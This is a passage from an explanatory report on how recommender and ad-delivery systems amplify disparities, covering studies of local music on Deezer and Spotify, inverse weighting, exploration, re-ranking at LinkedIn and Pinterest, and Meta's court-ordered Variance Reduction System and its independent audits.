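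NeuMF's effect on local music can reverse from one streaming service to another. Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, tested it on the records of 30,000 Deezer users in France, Germany and Brazil. Three of the six authors worked at Deezer. NeuMF recommended less local music than people in these countries listened to on Last.fm, but more on Deezer, with the same country labels and lists of ten songs.

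Last.fm and Deezer users had very different tastes. French Last.fm users' favourites were mostly older songs in English by bands such as Radiohead and Portishead, while French Deezer users' favourites included several recent French rap songs. The share of local music among Brazilian users was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm.

The results also depended on how artists were assigned to countries. French artists had 50% of labelled plays in France when Matrosova and colleagues classified artists by the country where they were mainly active, but only 34% when they used country of origin. In Germany, switching between these two labels reversed the direction of NeuMF's bias. Training on only one country's users, or recommending more songs, also reversed it in some cases. The researchers have published the Deezer data, so others could run the 100-round simulation on it to test whether the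 loop would increase local music's share.

### Australian music on Spotify

*Is Spotify’s AI ‘killing’ Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) examined Spotify itself, analysing 2.27 million tracks, 12,333 artists and 5,000 playlists from seven English-speaking countries in February 2025. The Victorian Music Development Office, which supports musicians in the Australian state of Victoria, commissioned and funded the research.

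The algorithmic playlists contained a quarter as many different tracks as the editors' playlists and were less likely to include local music. In every country, they closely resembled American playlists. Established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but only 22% of the Australian ones. An algorithm that favours well-known artists would therefore favour Americans even if it had no information about nationality. Comparing Australian and American artists of similar popularity would show whether nationality makes any further difference.

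Malik and Morrow argue that these playlists create a loop in which popular artists become more popular. But their data cover one moment, so they can't show whether the gap was growing. They did not find that algorithms were "killing" Australian music, which Will Page, Spotify's former chief economist, had claimed in an earlier report.

Australian music's share of streaming in Australia fell from 13.6% in 2021 to 9.5% in 2025, according to industry figures quoted in RMIT's *Rock is now Australia’s most popular streaming genre*. Spotify told The Music that algorithms select less than half of the streams on its service. If they selected half of all streams in Australia, and Australian music kept its 13.6% share of the rest, its share of algorithmic streams would have had to fall to 5.4% to produce the overall decline. A smaller fall would be enough if recommendations had also reduced how often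 people chose Australian music themselves, for example because people search for songs they first heard in a playlist.

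## Attempts to stop or reverse amplification

Correcting a disparity can also help explain it. If a company changes only one part of the feedback loop and a gap shrinks, that part probably contributed to the gap. This works best when the correction removes one suspected cause. Suppose engineers correct the log for position bias and women's share of recommendations rises from 20% to 25%. Position bias had then been lowering their share by five percentage points. A rule that reserves half of all places for women would close the gap whatever had caused it, so engineers would learn little about the cause from its success.

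### Weighting plays by the chance of being shown

Inverse weighting corrects the log itself. Take the earlier example of two songs that each appeal to half of all listeners, now with 1,000 listeners. The service shows Song A to each of them with probability 0.8 and Song B with probability 0.05. Each play then gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of showing that song to that listener:

estimated number who like a song = sum over its plays of 1 / (probability of showing it)

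| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners who see it | 800 | 50 |
| Plays | 400 | 25 |
| Weight of each play | 1.25 | 20 |
| Estimated number who like it | 500 | 500 |

The weights remove the whole 16-fold difference in plays.

The probabilities of showing a song have to be right for each listener, not just on average. Suppose the service shows Song B to 10% of the 500 people who would like it and to 1% of the other 500. The song gets 50 plays. Dividing by the average probability of 5.5% gives an estimate of 909 fans, while dividing by the fans' probability of 10% gives the correct 500.

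The method is also noisy for the items it is supposed to help. If 30 people instead of 25 happen to play Song B in the first example, the estimate rises to 600. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 97 listeners for B and 11 for A. Engineers can limit the noise by capping the weights, but a cap of 10 would cut the estimate for B to 250 and bring back half of the error.

A service that always shows the songs with the highest scores shows each song to a given listener with a probability of either 1 or 0. No weight can correct for a song that nobody saw, so inverse weighting needs some randomness in what the service shows.

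### Showing items the system is unsure about

Purely random recommendations would supply that randomness, but many would go to songs that hardly anyone wants. A more economical form of exploration adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of a play + 2 × standard error of the estimate

Suppose listeners have played one song 500 times in 5,000 showings. The estimate is 10%, the standard error is 0.4 points and the score is 10.8%. A newer song has one play in 20 showings, so its estimate is 5%, but its standard error is 4.9 points and its score is 14.7%. The service shows the newer song next. If that song has 11 plays after 220 showings, its estimate is still 5% but its score has dropped to 7.9%, and the service goes back to the first song. It has used about 200 showings to give the newer song a fair test.

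An ordinary randomized trial is a poor way to measure the benefit of exploration, because only the users who get unfamiliar items bear the disadvantages, while everyone shares what the system learns. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, a paper from Google, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that such trials often show no effect on engagement, or a negative one. In their trials, on a short-video service with billions of users, they divided the videos as well as the users. Each group of users saw only its own part of the catalogue, so the data from exploration could help only the group that produced it. This avoids the problem of shared training data that affected the retail trial.

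Exploration increased the number of videos that later found an audience, and other live experiments linked a larger pool of such videos to a better long-term experience for users. Some videos had therefore been unpopular because the system had not shown them enough. The researchers did not compare groups of creators, so it remains unknown whether exploration would narrow a gap between, say, male and female creators.

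### Re-ranking towards a target share

Re-ranking changes the order of the finished list without changing the log or the model. One common rule sets a minimum number of candidates from a group for every length of list. If the target is 40% women, the top three must include at least one woman, the top five at least two, the top eight at least three and the top ten at least four. The system fills each place with the highest-scoring remaining candidate unless that would break the rule.

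Suppose the women in a list rank 5th, 8th, 10th and 12th, and the rule moves them to 3rd, 5th, 8th and 10th. Their share of the top ten places rises from 30% to 40%. If exposure is proportional to 1/rank, their share of the top ten's exposure rises from 15% to 26%. A service can therefore meet its target for places and still fall well short of it in exposure.

LinkedIn used re-ranking of this kind in the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a live trial that aimed to match the gender mix of the results to that of all the candidates who fit the search. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and LinkedIn extended the method to all users of the tool. The company's business measures did not suffer, probably because many candidates had almost equal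 scores, so their original order mattered little to recruiters. The trial measured which candidates appeared in the results but not which ones got a job.

Re-ranking can only reorder the candidates the system has already retrieved. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja et al., 2023) reports that Pinterest, an image-sharing service, had to diversify retrieval as well as ranking to show a wider range of skin tones in beauty and fashion results. In live tests, the results became significantly more diverse, and measures of usefulness stayed level or improved.

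### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's correction for housing advertisements is the most closely documented. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its targeting tools and delivery system discriminated in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same day. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts who sees an advertisement while it is running.

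"Variance" here has a special meaning. It compares a group's share of the times an advertisement appeared on someone's screen (its impressions) with the group's "eligible share":

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women, and men get 40% of impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move this fraction of impressions from one group to another to match the eligible shares. Meta calculates variance separately for gender, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes.

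The same variance can be a much larger proportional change for a small group than for a large one. Suppose Black users have an eligible share of 12% and get 2% of impressions. The variance is again 10%, but they have lost five sixths of their expected exposure. Calculating variance separately for gender and race can also miss a combined disparity. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each have an eligible share of 25%, but get 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of impressions, respectively. The variance is then zero for both gender and race.

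The baseline, a group's eligible share, is its share of all the ad impressions that the people targeted by the advertiser received on Meta's services over the previous 30 days, rather than its share of those people. If an audience has 500 men who each saw 40 ads and 500 women who each saw 60, the eligible share of women is 60%. This accounts for differences in how much time people spend on Facebook, but it also makes Meta's recent ad delivery part of the standard. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that such goals should not depend on past delivery.

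### Changing the bids

VRS works through the advertising auction, where a small difference in an advertisement's value for men and women can produce a large skew. It multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that makes the advertisement more or less likely to win. In the earlier example, a job advertisement was worth 11 cents for a man and 9 cents for a woman, and competing values averaged 10 cents with a standard deviation of 1 cent. At least three adjustments would produce equal delivery:

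| Adjustment to bids | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| Raise bids for women by 22% | 84% | 84% |
| Raise bids for women by 11% and lower bids for men by 9% | 50% | 50% |
| Lower bids for men by 18% | 16% | 16% |

The last row shows levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. The variance is zero in the last three rows, so the formula gives them all the same result. The second row requires a larger budget, so an advertiser with a fixed one would run out of money sooner.

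According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the part of VRS that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's gender or race. It receives the latest variance measurement and a list of numbers that summarizes the potential viewer, and it predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. The correction can work only if those numbers carry information about gender and race, so VRS relies on proxies. Such proxies are also why deleting a gender field is ineffective.

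### What the court required

The settlement does not require low variance for every advertisement. It sets "coverage" targets, meaning the share of housing advertisements whose variance must be below a limit. The Justice Department (2023) gave the court these figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
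|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The targets were slightly lower when Meta counted all advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

Imana and colleagues object that coverage treats an advertisement with a thousand impressions the same as one with a million. The final target for race allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, which they used as a stand-in because Meta publishes data on them, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore, in principle, meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did so, but a separate target for large campaigns would have ruled it out.

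They also object to counting impressions instead of people. If 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal shares of the impressions.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta paid and the Justice Department approved, checked compliance every four months. Meta supplied totals for each advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage from them. Guidehouse wrote in one report that it had supplemented its analysis with artificial data because more detailed records were not available. It ran no advertisements of its own, so its reports are stronger evidence for the accuracy of Meta's arithmetic than of the underlying figures. By the end of 2024 it had issued five reports, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case.

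### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

Imana and colleagues carried out the first fully independent test. They ran the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. Advertisers must label real housing advertisements, so the researchers used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They ran each one on three audiences to measure race and three to measure gender, giving 36 pairs. Every advertisement had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and targeted 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

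The correction clearly worked for race. The variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. The gender tests are less informative because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 without VRS.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that used VRS, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is partly circular, since those advertisements are bound to be close to their own average. But estimates based on the numbers of voters whom Meta could match to accounts were almost the same, at 43% and 45%, so the circularity probably matters little. The researchers also showed the two versions of each advertisement to different people so that the versions wouldn't compete with each other, but each may have faced different rival advertisers.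 That could explain a few of the differences, but it is unlikely to have produced the same result 18 times.

The experiment tested cause, and its result supports the earlier audits. Changing how Meta delivered the advertisement removed most of the racial skew while the text, picture, budget and targeting stayed the same. The delivery system must therefore have been able to produce or prevent that skew. The experiment doesn't show whether the skew originally came from past clicks, because VRS corrects the result of the auction without removing whatever made the predictions differ.

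The advertisements with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.02% higher. The lower reach explains most of the higher cost, since reaching 9.82% fewer people with the same money raises the cost per person by about 11%. Without VRS, the advertisement for the hair product reached mostly Black users and women. When the researchers looked at each group separately, both groups saw less of this advertisement with VRS in four of six comparisons. A smaller variance therefore did not mean that more people in the underserved group heard about an opportunity.

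### The same advertisement, labelled as a job

In Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company said it planned to extend VRS to US employment and credit advertisements later that year. The settlement did not require this. To compare the three versions, Imana and colleagues ran the hair advertisement under each label, on three audiences:

| Label | Black users' share of impressions |
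|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment | 55–60% |
| Credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Only the housing label brought the variance below 10%. The employment and credit labels closed a small part of the gap. The researchers conclude that Meta applied looser standards where no court was enforcing compliance.

That is the most natural explanation, but the evidence comes from one advertisement. Even the housing rules allow almost a fifth of large campaigns to exceed the 10% limit for race, so Meta could meet a lenient target for jobs by correcting most advertisements well and a few badly. A hair product advertisement may also be unusual for a system trained on job advertisements. Repeating the comparison with a dozen real job advertisements, which advertisers must label, would require Meta to supply uncorrected versions.

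### Splitting the budget

The higher cost may not be necessary for equal delivery. Imana and colleagues replaced one $20 campaign under VRS with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, each group they examined saw more of the advertisement with the split budget, and each person cost less to reach.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If reaching a woman costs 12 cents and reaching a man costs 8 cents, $10 for each group buys 83 women and 125 men, so women make up 40% of the audience. The researchers present the method as a benchmark, not a finished replacement. They could use it because voter records gave them each person's race and gender. Ordinary advertisers don't have this information, and Meta doesn't let them target housing advertisements by gender. Meta could split the budget for advertisers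 using the race estimates it already uses for VRS. The comparison makes it hard to argue that any correction must cost as much as VRS did.

### After the court's oversight

The court approved the settlement on 27 June 2022. Meta's duty to run VRS, and the court's power to enforce it, would last until 27 June 2026. The two sides could have asked the court to change the agreement, but a copy of the docket from 3 November 2025, in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists no filing after January 2023. Unless the court changed the agreement in the remaining eight months, the requirement expired and Meta became free to keep VRS, weaken it or switch it off. It is unclear which it has done.

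The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The Justice Department's promise not to sue again over the same allegations would also have expired at the end of the term.

Meta's limits on targeting were still in force shortly before the deadline. *Special Ad Categories*, a Meta guide for developers updated on 21 May 2026, bars advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products in the United States from selecting people by gender or postcode and from using Lookalike Audiences. These rules do not cover delivery, the process by which Meta's system selects who in the targeted audience sees an ad.

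Outsiders could cheaply check whether VRS is still running by rerunning the 36 pairs, which had a total budget of $1,440. If the housing label no longer changes who sees the advertisements, Meta has probably switched the system off.

### Do corrections last?

VRS corrects each advertisement as it runs. A recommender that retrains on its own results might learn from the more balanced data after a correction and need less correcting, as happened in the simulation that moved male musicians down the list. But the original skew might instead keep returning, and the recommender would still need correcting.

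Holzleitner and colleagues tested two re-ranking methods in their 50-round simulation. The first, xQuAD, favours less popular items, meaning those outside the smallest set that accounts for 80% of all interactions. The second, calibration, is designed to give each user the same mix of popular and obscure items as their history contains. Both have a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much predicted accuracy the system gives up.

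On the larger set of film ratings, both methods kept popularity bias lower for all 50 rounds, but only at strong settings of 0.6 or 0.8. On the Epinions product data, where most users have rated very few items, they sometimes had little effect even at those settings. xQuAD was often better than calibration at getting obscure items recommended. One possible reason is that calibration matches recommendations to the user's history, which changes as the user makes new choices. If half of a user's 100 past choices are hits and 65% of the next 50 are, the history becomes 55% hits, and calibration allows a more popular list than before.

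A correction can also reach its target and still leave a gap between groups. Holzleitner and colleagues summarize a study by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated contact suggestions on a service like LinkedIn. Without a correction, the suggestions increasingly favoured the male majority. Fairness rules improved the overall result, but the minority remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

A small calculation, separate from that simulation, shows how this can happen. Suppose women are 30% of members, and people who come across a woman connect with her 80% as often as they would with a man. Half of new connections come from suggestions, and half from people finding each other through existing connections. If suggestions also follow existing connections, women's share of connections shrinks towards zero. If the service instead makes 30% of its suggestions women, their share settles at about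 22%. It stays below 30% because the correction doesn't change whom people accept or whom they meet without suggestions. To raise women's share of connections to 30%, the service would have to make about 40% of its suggestions women.

In the simulation by Holzleitner and colleagues, the re-ranking stayed on throughout. Their results therefore concern a permanent correction, and a temporary one could behave very differently. In the model with two equally appealing groups of songs, suppose a correction has reduced group A's share of clicks to 51% and the service then removes it. These are A's shares in the following rounds:

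| k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 52% | 54% | 58% | 65% | 78% |

A temporary correction is enough if exposure responds to clicks proportionally or more weakly, but if exposure responds more strongly, the gap returns soon after the correction ends. Holzleitner and colleagues have published their code, so others could rerun the simulation with re-ranking switched off after round 25 to see whether popularity bias returns.
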